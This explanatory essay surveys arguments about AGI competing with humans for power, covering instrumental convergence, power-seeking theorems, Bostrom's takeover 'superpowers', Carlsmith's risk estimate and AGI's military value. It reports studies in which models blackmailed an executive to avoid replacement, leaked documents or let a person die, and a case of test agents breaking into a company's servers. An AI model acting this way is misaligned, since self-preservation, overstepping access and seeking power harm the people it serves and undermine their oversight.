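# Competition between humans and artificial general intelligence for power in war, intelligence gathering and civic life

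## What does it mean to compete with AGI for power?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Such a system could plan a military campaign, work out what a rival company or state intends, and take part in politics, all of which people have always used to gain power over one another. Analysts ask who would end up with that power. Some expect a contest between people and machines, others expect a contest among people who use the machines as weapons, and some doubt that there will be much of a contest.

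### The main terms

An example of AGI would be a single system that could draft a contract, find the fault in a payroll program and plan a convoy's route, each about as well as a competent professional. A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays. Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field, so it would outdo the best trial lawyers in court and the best mathematicians at proofs. Neither term has a precise boundary. Experts disagree over whether AGI is decades away or already here, according to *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*.

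An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. A system that compares air fares, buys the ticket and moves the traveller's meetings is an agent, while a chatbot that only lists flight prices is not. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) divides agency into goal-directedness, intelligence and the means to act on the world. A chess program is goal-directed because it picks the moves that lead to a win. A language model that has only learned to predict human text is not goal-directed, but developers usually add goals afterwards, when they train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. The paper claims that the dangers it describes require all three properties, so removing any one of them would deal with most of the risk of losing control of an AI system.

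Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. For example, a firm might reward a customer-service system for every complaint it closes, and the system might learn to close complaints without solving them. Nobody wanted that, but the system hasn't malfunctioned, because it does well at the goal it acquired.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system. The firm would have lost control if copies of its complaints system were running on computers it could not find or switch off. A real case in July 2026 partly resembled this. AI agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing for hacking skill reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then moved to contain the agents, and it described the attack in a technical report that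 August. The case was not a loss of control as defined here, because people could still stop the agents.

An agent that sought power would work against the people who wanted to stop it, unlike an ordinary accident. Contamination, for example, may be hard to clean up, but, as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out, it isn't trying to spread.

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes, including when others resist, as when a mayor closes a road over drivers' protests. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales distinguishes power over someone (getting that person to do what they otherwise would not) from the power to do a broad range of things. Being under another's power is not always a loss. A basketball team, for example, agrees to let a decent coach decide who plays where. Bales therefore looks for more specific losses. AI systems might hold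 illegitimate power over people (domination), leave people unable to find food and shelter or to build a meaningful life (incapacitation), or end humanity's say in how civilisation develops (disenfranchisement). One of these losses can occur without the others. For example, people could live in comfort, with nobody ordering them about, and still have no say in how civilisation develops.

Bales also points out that AI systems could gain vast power without taking it from people, so anyone who predicts human disempowerment has to argue separately that people would lose power. Much of the writing on AI takeover skips this point. He concludes that the most radical losses would require extremely strong AI systems, and he finds the case for expecting such systems speculative.

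### Who the rival is

AI systems could take power, people could hand it to them, or a few people could use AI to take it from everyone else.

In a takeover, people compete with the AI system itself. For example, officers might decide to replace an AI system that manages an army's supplies, and the system might lock them out of the network. The officers would need to know how to build systems that accept correction and how to defeat a system that resists it.

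Delegation means handing a decision to an AI system, formally or by routinely approving what it proposes. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) imagines the head of a company whose AI system talks with all its customers every day and has learned a model of society too complex for any human to follow. A passenger in a self-driving car knows where the car should go and why, but the chief executive doesn't understand the company's system well enough to weigh the options it identifies, and eventually tells it to maximise profits. The system may then cause harm the executive never wanted, wherever it calculates that the company can escape the legal cost, which is a form of misalignment. Even a perfectly well-behaved system would leave the executive with little power over the company. It is hard to name a rival here. Much of the pressure to delegate would come from other companies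 that have already done so, and people who want their decisions back would have to persuade one another. Some researchers call the result gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in one role after another, without a seizure of power.

Suppose a president wants to stay in office after losing an election. He needs police officers to clear the streets, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems that obey only him run the police force's drones and vehicles, he no longer needs the officers to cooperate. The public's rival for power is then the president, whose AI systems do exactly what he intends. Aligning them better with his wishes makes everyone else worse off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that this tension is real, because misaligned AGI risks catastrophe while aligned AGI creates a substantial risk that people will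 misuse it catastrophically. They think some ways of aligning AI systems could, in principle, avoid adding to the danger of misuse.

One of these shifts can also lead to another. The usual takeover argument, as Bales sets it out, assumes that people will already have handed AI systems a great deal of power, including in armies and economies, so delegation would come first. A ruler who seized a country with the help of AI systems might later be unable to control those systems.

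### What joins war, intelligence and citizenship

Specialists mostly treat warfare, intelligence gathering and civic life as separate subjects, but governing involves all three. Armed force lets an actor compel others, and intelligence helps it decide where and when to act. Citizenship, meaning membership of a political community with its rights, duties and share in government, determines who may command both.

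A naval blockade depends on military force, intelligence and civic institutions together. Ships enforce it, analysts work out which cargo vessels to stop, and an elected government orders it, pays for it out of taxes and answers for it at the next election. If an AI system took over the analysts' work, it would influence where the ships went even if every ship had a human captain. If AI systems crewed the ships as well, the government could keep the blockade going with the cooperation of far fewer citizens. Gaining power in one domain therefore brings power in the others, and a safeguard in one domain, such as requiring a captain to approve each boarding, may do little if people have already given up control of the other two. A milder version exists in business, where companies use competitive intelligence, the lawful collection and analysis of information about rivals, to guide their investment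 decisions.

AI systems could gain influence in war, intelligence gathering and civic life without any legal status. It is a separate question whether they could also acquire legal personhood, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties, as companies already do.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The worry is about as old as the electronic computer. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), discussed it in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). A French friar, Dominique Dubarle, had imagined a machine that would govern a whole society. Wiener feared that a group of people would use such a machine to tighten their hold on everyone else, though he did not expect it to take control on its own. Ten years later, in an article in *Science*, he warned that a machine that learned from war games might win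 on points but ruin the country it was fighting for if the scoring left out what the country wanted, a problem now called misalignment. He added that the machine might act too fast for anyone to step in.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in a discussion of fully automated military production and operations. In the same year Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, published *March of the Machines*, which treats a machine takeover as all but inevitable. Warwick argued that people will keep handing work to machines because automation is profitable, and that arms races will push weapons towards more autonomy. He also argued that, among machines that modify themselves, those that drift towards a "will to survive" will resist being switched off.

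Reviewers were not persuaded. John Durant replied in the *New Statesman* that computers were expressions of human power, things that people use. V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva argued in the journal *Human Physiology* that people could turn other machines against any that rebelled. This assumes that the other machines would side with humans. Bales leaves that open, since it depends partly on whether people would have anything to offer an AI ally and whether AI systems could cooperate more easily with one another than with humans. Warwick's timing was certainly wrong, as the blurb of the 1997 edition promised robots with the brain power of cats within five years.

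In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains, describes a war between humans over whether to build godlike machines. The "Cosmists" want to build them, while the "Terrans" would rather go to war than take that risk. The war is fought with late twenty-first-century weapons and kills billions of people.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) which skills an AI system would need in order to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, lists the six "superpowers" he came up with:

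- intelligence amplification, with which a system improves itself
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research, for creating military force and surveillance
- economic productivity, for earning the money that pays for the rest

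A system has a superpower only if it outdoes the other agents around it. One superpower can also produce another, since a system that is good enough at AI research might build the social skills it lacks.

### Whether danger depends on generality

A list of particular skills does not fit easily into a debate about *general* intelligence. The usual link between the two is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version adds up the agent's expected score in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) infers that if two agents of very different intelligence have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the more intelligent one will typically succeed. Much of this is true by definition, because the measure already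 counts success at goals. But a high total over all environments does not guarantee success in a particular one, and the environment here includes many people who bargain, form alliances and start out with all the weapons.

*Defining dangerous AI* (2025), a paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*, argues that the typical concept of AGI ignores how other agents affect what an AI system can do and how it will behave. It proposes instead the concept of "power-intelligence", an agent's capacity to exert influence across a class of similar environments that contain several agents. It defines an AI system as dangerous when the system combines high power-intelligence with relations to other agents that might reward harming them. The relations it examines include competition, dependence and complementarity. A system that depended on people to run its power stations would have a reason to keep them alive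 and willing to work. If robots took over the power stations and the system still competed with people, the same abilities would become far more dangerous.

An online essay, *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, makes the same point with an everyday example, in which an AI system that cannot solve a Rubik's Cube by hand can pay or persuade someone who can. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* makes a related argument about tools with narrow expertise, such as a biological model that helps a malicious expert design a weapon. This is a good reason to worry about narrow AI, but it is more about damage than power, because a tool that helps to kill many people does not necessarily help anyone to govern the survivors.

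The objection seems right conceptually, and it changes what to look for. When a system qualifies as AGI matters less than whether it can persuade, plan and break into computers better than the people it faces, and what those people still control. In practice, AGI and these abilities may arrive close together. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher quoted in NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, singled out persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity. He expects strategic thinking to improve if AI systems are given tasks such as running a company. Businesses have strong incentives to give them such tasks.

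### Capabilities and timelines in late 2026

AI systems have recently improved faster than most forecasters expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of results. He had predicted that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was a higher forecast than most, but they reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, although formal validation may take years. But progress is uneven. Turner calls AI capabilities "spiky", with weaknesses in common sense alongside superhuman mathematics, and Todd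 sees no large effects on economic output or employment so far. The most striking gains are also in fields where someone can check the answer, so mathematics scores are weak evidence of how well AI can make judgements that have no answer key, such as whether a rival government is bluffing.

Experts disagree widely about when superintelligence will arrive. Turner thinks it could be 12 to 18 months away. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November for the military news site Defense One that some experts think it may arrive as soon as 2027, as AI speeds up research and perhaps sets off a runaway loop. The research group AI Futures had described superintelligence arriving in late 2027 in its scenario *AI 2027*, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed as science fiction. The group moved its forecast to 2034 at the end of 2025, according to The Independent's *AI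 ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Todd cites an estimate that events have since run at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. If that pace held, which it may not, the scenario's superintelligence would arrive in 2028 or early 2029. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy, rejects the framing altogether. Neuroscience News reported his view that society shapes how far AI can go and that computer scientists are often poor judges of this. His objection is more relevant to power than to dates, since even a system that arrived next year would start with only the access that people had given it or had failed to protect.

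## Why might an AGI seek power over people?

Power helps with almost any goal, so an AGI might compete with people for it even if its goal were dull and it neither resented people nor enjoyed ruling them. Suppose a retailer tells an AI agent to keep a warehouse stocked. If someone switches the agent off, the shelves go empty. More money would let it buy in bulk, and access to a supplier's computers would let it move its own orders up the queue. Staying switched on and breaking into those computers would therefore both help the agent fill the shelves, although nobody told it to do either.

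### Different goals, similar means

Agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in 2008, and Bostrom built on it in *Superintelligence*. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* examines Bostrom's argument step by step. In that argument, intelligence does not determine what an agent wants, so a superintelligence could care only about calculating the digits of pi. It would still calculate more digits if it stayed switched on and nobody changed its goal. Bostrom also lists better thinking, better technology and more resources as useful intermediate goals. He infers that a superintelligence would probably pursue all of these, whatever its final goal. This would put it in conflict with people, who can switch it off and who use energy and materials that it could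 use to build and run computers.

The argument is weakest where it infers that an agent would pursue power because power would be useful to it. Gallow says a billion dollars would help him with his own projects, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the law. The degree of pursuit matters too, since nearly everyone wants a salary, but few people rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many kinds of intelligent agent would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost its own. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and thinks nobody has established it.

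Defenders sometimes reply that getting resources would have far smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence than for a person. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is already guessing at the agent's desires. This seems only partly right, because a more capable system is less likely to fail, whatever it wants, and the risk of failure is one of Gallow's own reasons for not chasing a fortune.

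Other philosophers have criticized particular parts of the argument. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. According to a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, even if they are right, developers will probably build systems that protect their goals, because people roughly do the same and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and finds that neither of the two accounts he examines supports the conclusion that AI would be dangerous.

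### What the mathematics proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave part of the idea a mathematical proof. They model an agent that moves between states of the world, each of which carries a reward, and that always follows the plan with the highest total reward. They define the power of a state *s* roughly as how well the agent could expect to do from there:

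Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V(*s*) is the total reward the agent would collect from *s* onwards if it acted as well as possible. R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because power concerns only what the agent can still bring about. E is an average over the rewards the agent might have. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when the distant future counts almost as much as the present.

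The theorem is that states with more options give an agent more power for most reward functions, and that moving towards them is usually the best plan. "Most" is defined here by taking any assignment of rewards to states, shuffling the rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting how many of the shuffled versions favour each choice.

In a toy example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. It could remain for ever in any of four states: one on the left, two on the right, and shutdown. If only the long-run average reward matters, shutting down is best only when its reward is the highest of the four, which happens in a quarter of the ways to shuffle the rewards. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that avoiding shutdown is best for at least three-quarters of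 the shuffled versions, where the earlier paper had proved at least half. The share grows with the number of options. They suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

The proof assumes that the agent is perfectly optimal and that the larger set of options contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one. Its result about actions applies only where the agent could not reach the same states by doing something else. The proof covers only keeping options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would take resources at the expense of others.

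Thorstad objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting its options. Suppose an engineer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. Dreamland offers more options than either room, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it. If that is right, engineers have an easy fix for the danger. But if a clever agent would stay out because it sees that all the ways of counting sheep are effectively the same, then the number of options is a poor guide to behaviour.

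He also doubts that we can learn much about real goals from shuffled ones. A man who helps an old woman across the road might value helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a thief, but that doesn't show he nearly became one, and adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make it more likely that he would have become a criminal. This is a good point about people, who mostly learn decent values somehow, but the two sides disagree about whether training does the same for AI systems.

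Gallow also starts from random goals but gets a much weaker result. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Given two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, some biases appear, but they are modest in his illustration, where the chances that she prefers each of three actions are about 38%, 33% and 29%. Sia leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires and give her more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk quickly would waste time by amassing resources first. If an agent is new and disruptive, its survival may even leave more to chance than its shutdown would.

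The two results differ largely because of what the agent can care about. In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent cares only about the state it reaches. Gallow lets it care about everything, including how it got there, so an agent that loves calculating pi might not want to stop to fight humanity. Real systems probably fall in between, since developers reward results but also penalise some methods, such as lying. No developer picks goals at random, however. Gallow assumes random goals for the sake of argument, and says that understanding the danger requires more empirical work and less speculation.

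### What training might produce

The empirical question is what goals a system learns in training. Training can go wrong in two familiar ways. First, the reward may be a poor measure of what people want. Thorstad cites a simulated agent that was rewarded when it could see few dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head. Second, the system may learn a goal that works only in training. An agent trained to open chests with keys began to collect keys for their own sake, and when keys were plentiful it ignored the chests.

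Thorstad accepts that such errors will happen and that some will escape notice, but he doubts they will be large enough to be dangerous. A system that cared slightly too much about green tea, for example, would be misaligned but no cause for worry. He also argues that the well-known failures come from simple agents, whereas language models understand a great deal about morality. When he asked GPT-4o, an already dated OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

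A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about a system's goals, though, because a system with bad goals would have a reason to pass such a test. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a system can know how people want it to behave, and pass every test of that knowledge, without having the goals they hoped for.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested how 16 models from several developers respond to threats such as being replaced, and published the results in its 2025 report *Agentic Misalignment*. In one scenario, a model handled email for a fictional company and could send messages without anyone's approval. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, OpenAI's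 GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

Anthropic also varied the motive. Some models did harm when they faced only replacement, and some when the company's new direction merely conflicted with the goal in their instructions. In another scenario, models could leak confidential documents to a rival firm that shared their goal. In the most contrived one, they could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die in a server room. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of how wording affects opinions about AI, reproduces part of Anthropic's account. According to that text, models from every major provider in the test showed at least some willingness to do such harm, and they deliberately reasoned their way to it. If so, a model's moral knowledge does not guarantee moral conduct, which weakens Thorstad's argument from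 GPT-4o.

But the scenarios were highly artificial. The experimenters made the affair obvious and left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so a model might have treated the scenario as a story that called for blackmail. Claude Opus 4's behavior counts against that explanation, because it resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This evidence isn't conclusive, since what a model writes about its situation is an imperfect guide to how it processes the situation.

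Anthropic knew of no such case in real use when it published the report. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did hit a real company, but it arose from a test of hacking skill. The models in Anthropic's experiments are also more than a year old, so their rates should not be applied to the systems of late 2026. The experiments do establish that a threat of replacement, or a conflict of goals, can be enough to make a capable model act against the people it works for, without anyone asking it to. Blackmailing one executive is still far short of trying to disempower humanity, and Thorstad's question about degree remains open.

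### Carlsmith's estimate

In 2021, when he worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith tried to estimate the probability that the whole argument was true. He split it into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
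| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

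The first figure reflects his own and colleagues' forecasts of AI progress. He gives the second because planning and an understanding of power would help with many tasks people want done, though he allows that collections of narrow systems might also do those tasks.

He is torn on the third claim. Developers search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, and they neither directly control nor fully understand the goals those systems end up with. But training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it, ordinary tests should catch many problems, and fear of lawsuits or regulation should put companies off systems they don't trust. If the problem is hard, he thinks a very costly failure becomes fairly likely, because less careful developers will go ahead and put pressure on the rest. He gives the fifth claim only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about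 six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from humans losing control. He says he has not thought much about the sixth.

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He never meant the figure to be precise. When he tried low and high values for the claims, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also warns that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it. In November 2025 Carlsmith joined Anthropic, one of the companies that build the systems he wrote about, to help design Claude's character.

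The arithmetic mainly helps show where people disagree. A reader who thinks that recent progress has settled the first two claims can set both to 100%, which gives an overall probability of just under 10%. Thorstad's objections concern the third and fourth claims. A reader who found them convincing enough to cut both claims to 10%, and kept the original figures for the other four, would get about 0.2%.

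### Getting power against opposition

In his section on competition for power, Carlsmith argues that whether a power-seeking system succeeds depends on both what it can do and the opposition it meets. People would have better ways to detect and contain bad behaviour than they do now, and many would have AI systems to help them. An AI system that outperforms the best individual experts might still lose to a large organisation with good technology. It would have to hide its activity from banks, employers and governments, and it might need computers, money or factories that it could not obtain quietly. But copies of one system might coordinate far better than any group of people, and automated factories and weapons would be easier to take over than ones that need human crews.

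People could lose power to AI systems even if no single system beats everyone. Carlsmith compares people's possible position with that of chimpanzees, which have no say in how the world is run even though no single human rules it. AI systems with different goals might compete with one another and get in each other's way. But people could still lose out if most of the capable systems sought power in unintended ways and also ran most of science and the economy. Much of this could happen peacefully, through the sale of useful services, and in this respect Carlsmith's worry is close to gradual disempowerment.

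Early failures would give people a chance to respond. Carlsmith thinks governments might then pass laws or ban certain systems, and notes that societies have held back from human cloning and, after accidents, from nuclear power, but he doesn't rely on such a response. Penalising a system for lying may teach it to tell only the lies that nobody can detect, and more capable systems would be better at judging which misdeeds people will notice. Warnings may then become rarer while the problem stays the same.

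Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, oppose this argument more confidently. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish capability from power and expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue that an organisation would not trust a system with important decisions until it had proved reliable in lesser ones. In their view, a system that took orders so literally that it would wreck the world to make paperclips would already have failed at much smaller jobs. They regard the problem of systems deceiving their testers as an engineering one that developers can work on before and after release.

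This argument is a strong answer to the crude paperclip story, but it is weaker against a system that does its small jobs well because it is competent, and whose goals diverge from its owner's only when the stakes change. It also assumes that organisations will be patient. Carlsmith expects competition to erode that patience, since a company that waits for proof may lose customers to one that doesn't. An AI agent can also sometimes gain access that nobody gave it, as the agents at Hugging Face did. Still, the disagreement is partly about speed. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people will have years to find and fix failures.

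### Would AI systems turn to military means?

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, argue that almost any advanced AI system would want weapons. They start with a self-improving system whose goals have no limit in space or time, such as making as many people happy as possible. Such goals would conflict with those of the system's creators, nation states, other development teams and other AI systems. Even a benevolent system would therefore need the military means to defeat these rivals.

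An AGI might not want to improve itself. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI system would have much the same reasons to fear a more capable successor as people have. His argument implies that two items on Bostrom's list can conflict, since a system that wants to survive with its goals intact may not want to create something smarter that might replace it. Turchin and Denkenberger also describe a "parent" system that tries to switch off a faulty "child", which resists because it is more intelligent. They suggest that the parent would first have to solve the problem of AI safety for itself.

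The argument that an AGI would seek power depends even more on the assumption that its goals are unlimited. Gallow's milk-delivery agent, for example, has no conflict with nation states. Turchin and Denkenberger respond that a system with no interest in world domination can be ignored because it would probably have little effect on events. This seems wrong, because an AI system could run a country's army exactly as its government wished, with no other aims, and it would matter a great deal who gave the orders.

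Rivalry also need not lead to war. Turchin and Denkenberger quote earlier work by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in whose model rational agents trade as long as they gain more from trade than they would from force. Conflict therefore depends on the balance of strength, which depends on timing. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if a thousand teams succeeded at random times within one year, the first two would finish about eight hours apart, though they concede that most AI teams are not working on AGI. If several systems had similar strength, they expect something like a cold war, in which even two benevolent systems might arm because neither could be sure that the other was honest about its goals. A slow takeoff, in which AI systems improve gradually, makes this more likely. A very fast one might leave the first system so far ahead that it could disarm everyone else with little violence.

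Turchin and Denkenberger use "military" for any instrument that can kill an opponent or change his will without negotiation, which includes hacking and disinformation as well as bombs. This broad definition makes it plausible that a system in a serious conflict would want military means, but it also makes the claim much weaker than it first appears. They do argue that a young system that was short of time and not yet superintelligent might choose a crude, violent plan, such as provoking a nuclear war, because a subtle one would take too much computation.

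Turchin and Denkenberger's most persuasive point is that an AI system would gain power more easily by working with its owners than by rebelling, particularly if those owners had money and wanted to dominate others. A rebel would have to escape its owners and rebuild itself at the same time, with more enemies and nobody to help if something broke. They therefore expect a military project to gain power first. In that case, the system would not need to reason its way to a military goal, because its owners would have given it one.

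## Would AGI give its owner a decisive military advantage?

AGI would probably make the armed forces that owned it much stronger. It is less likely to give them a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose their will on all rivals. Some rivals have nuclear weapons, and a state that can still destroy its enemy's cities is very hard to coerce, even if its army is losing.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted the opposite in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of his widely read 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Zweibelson (2026) goes further in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that conventional strategic thinking cannot cope with AGI at all. Both predictions depend on how much intelligence alone can do to win a war.

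### How intelligence becomes military strength

One way AGI could give its owner a decisive military advantage is by speeding up weapons research. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, navies would have sensors that nobody had expected until the end of the century. The last of twelve planned American missile submarines would not yet have made its first deployment.

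But people would still have to turn an AGI's designs into weapons, as James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, points out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. If AGI had a brilliant idea for making swarms of drones work, someone would need to build factories and settle many small questions about production, and then an army would need to learn to use the drones. The people involved want different things and don't tell one another everything they know. Fearon therefore suspects that the largest military gains would go to whichever country reorganised its defence industry best, which depends more on its government and society than on its AGI. Such changes can be slow. A paper from OpenAI compares the present with the early Cold War, when new technologies forced states to rethink their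 security, and notes that this took decades.

AGI could also help to mass-produce autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them, but supply would limit their use. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that modern firepower is so destructive that no system would survive for long in a battle between advanced armies. An army that relied on AGI would need a constant flow of replacements and could fight only as fast as they arrived. The recent US war with Iran showed how war can strain supply by heavily depleting the US stock of munitions, according to a summary in *Featured Reports* from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.

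Better planning would help less than it might seem, because the enemy also plans. Weisiger points out that Germany's successful invasion of France in 1940 was a huge gamble. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. An AGI might find the best available gamble, but it could still fail. An opponent can also make itself unpredictable on purpose. Fearon notes that if a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two lines of attack, no amount of intelligence will reveal the choice before the order goes out. Logistics looks like a more dependable gain because it depends less on outguessing an opponent, but better delivery schedules can't make up for a failure to produce enough shells.

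Weisiger thinks AGI is most likely to outclass people in cyber operations, where it could find and exploit weaknesses much faster than human hackers. He doubts that this would leave an enemy defenceless. Russia has had every reason to use its best cyber weapons against Ukraine, but it has not managed to disable Ukrainian society. Armed forces can also "air-gap" their most important computers (physically separate them from other networks), and Weisiger sees no reliable way for an AGI to get across. This is a little too reassuring, because Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably crossed an air gap on infected USB sticks. An air gap makes an attack slower and less certain, but its security depends on the people who work on either side of it.

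Fearon adds that cyberattacks could make both sides more cautious. A commander who doesn't know whether the enemy has got into his systems can't be sure a complex operation will work, so starting a war becomes riskier. The danger would come from a one-sided advantage. A state whose AGI could clear its own networks of intruders and also disable the enemy's communications might win a great deal in the short run. Fearon says he doesn't know whether this is realistic.

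Faster command is the last of the main routes to a decisive advantage. Small Wars Journal imagines software agents defending friendly data and attacking enemy systems in the first seconds of a war. Armed forces are a long way from this. In January, The Washington Times (2026) reported the view of executives at Scale AI that current language models mostly help junior staff to summarise emails and draft memos, and that advanced sensors and weapons still cannot be connected quickly. Scale AI has an interest in saying so, since it sells the military AI meant to fix these problems. Foreign Policy (2026) warned that general-purpose AI systems fail in unfamiliar ways, are vulnerable to hacking and have lied to their own users in tests. A fast system that misreads a situation makes its mistake before anyone can correct it, and even a system that reads it perfectly is limited by how long ships take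 to arrive.

### What numbers are worth

Some of these routes would give an army better weapons, and others would give it more of them. A simple model from the First World War shows why the difference matters. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester assumed that each side in a battle loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*

d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

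*A* and *B* are the numbers of units on the two sides. The effectiveness of one unit, *a* or *b*, is the number of enemies it destroys per minute. Multiplying the first equation by *aA* and the second by *bB* makes the right-hand sides equal, so *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle. If this difference is positive, side *A* wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the *square* of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force does more shooting and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

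Suppose 1,000 drones fight 500 equally good ones. The larger force destroys all 500 and loses about 134, leaving √(1,000² − 500²), or about 866. If the smaller force's drones are twice as effective, it still loses, and about 707 of the larger force's drones survive. The smaller force's drones must be four times as effective for the two sides to wipe each other out.

Cheap drones do very well in this model. If $100 million buys either 100 aircraft at $1 million each or 10,000 drones at $10,000 each, each aircraft would have to be 10,000 times as effective as a drone to break even. By the same arithmetic, AGI that made every drone ten times as effective would raise an army's strength tenfold, while AGI that cut the price to a tenth would raise it a hundredfold, because the same budget would buy ten times as many drones. Planning can also help a lot. A force of 707 would lose to 1,000 equally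 good opponents, but it would fight them to a draw if it could catch them in two separate groups of 500.

Weaker states can buy cheap drones too. The defence analyst Scharre (2026) argues that drones and AI are narrowing the military gap between the United States and its adversaries, and that the war with Iran was America's first experience of this. If he is right, a rich country may become less dominant even as these technologies make its own forces stronger.

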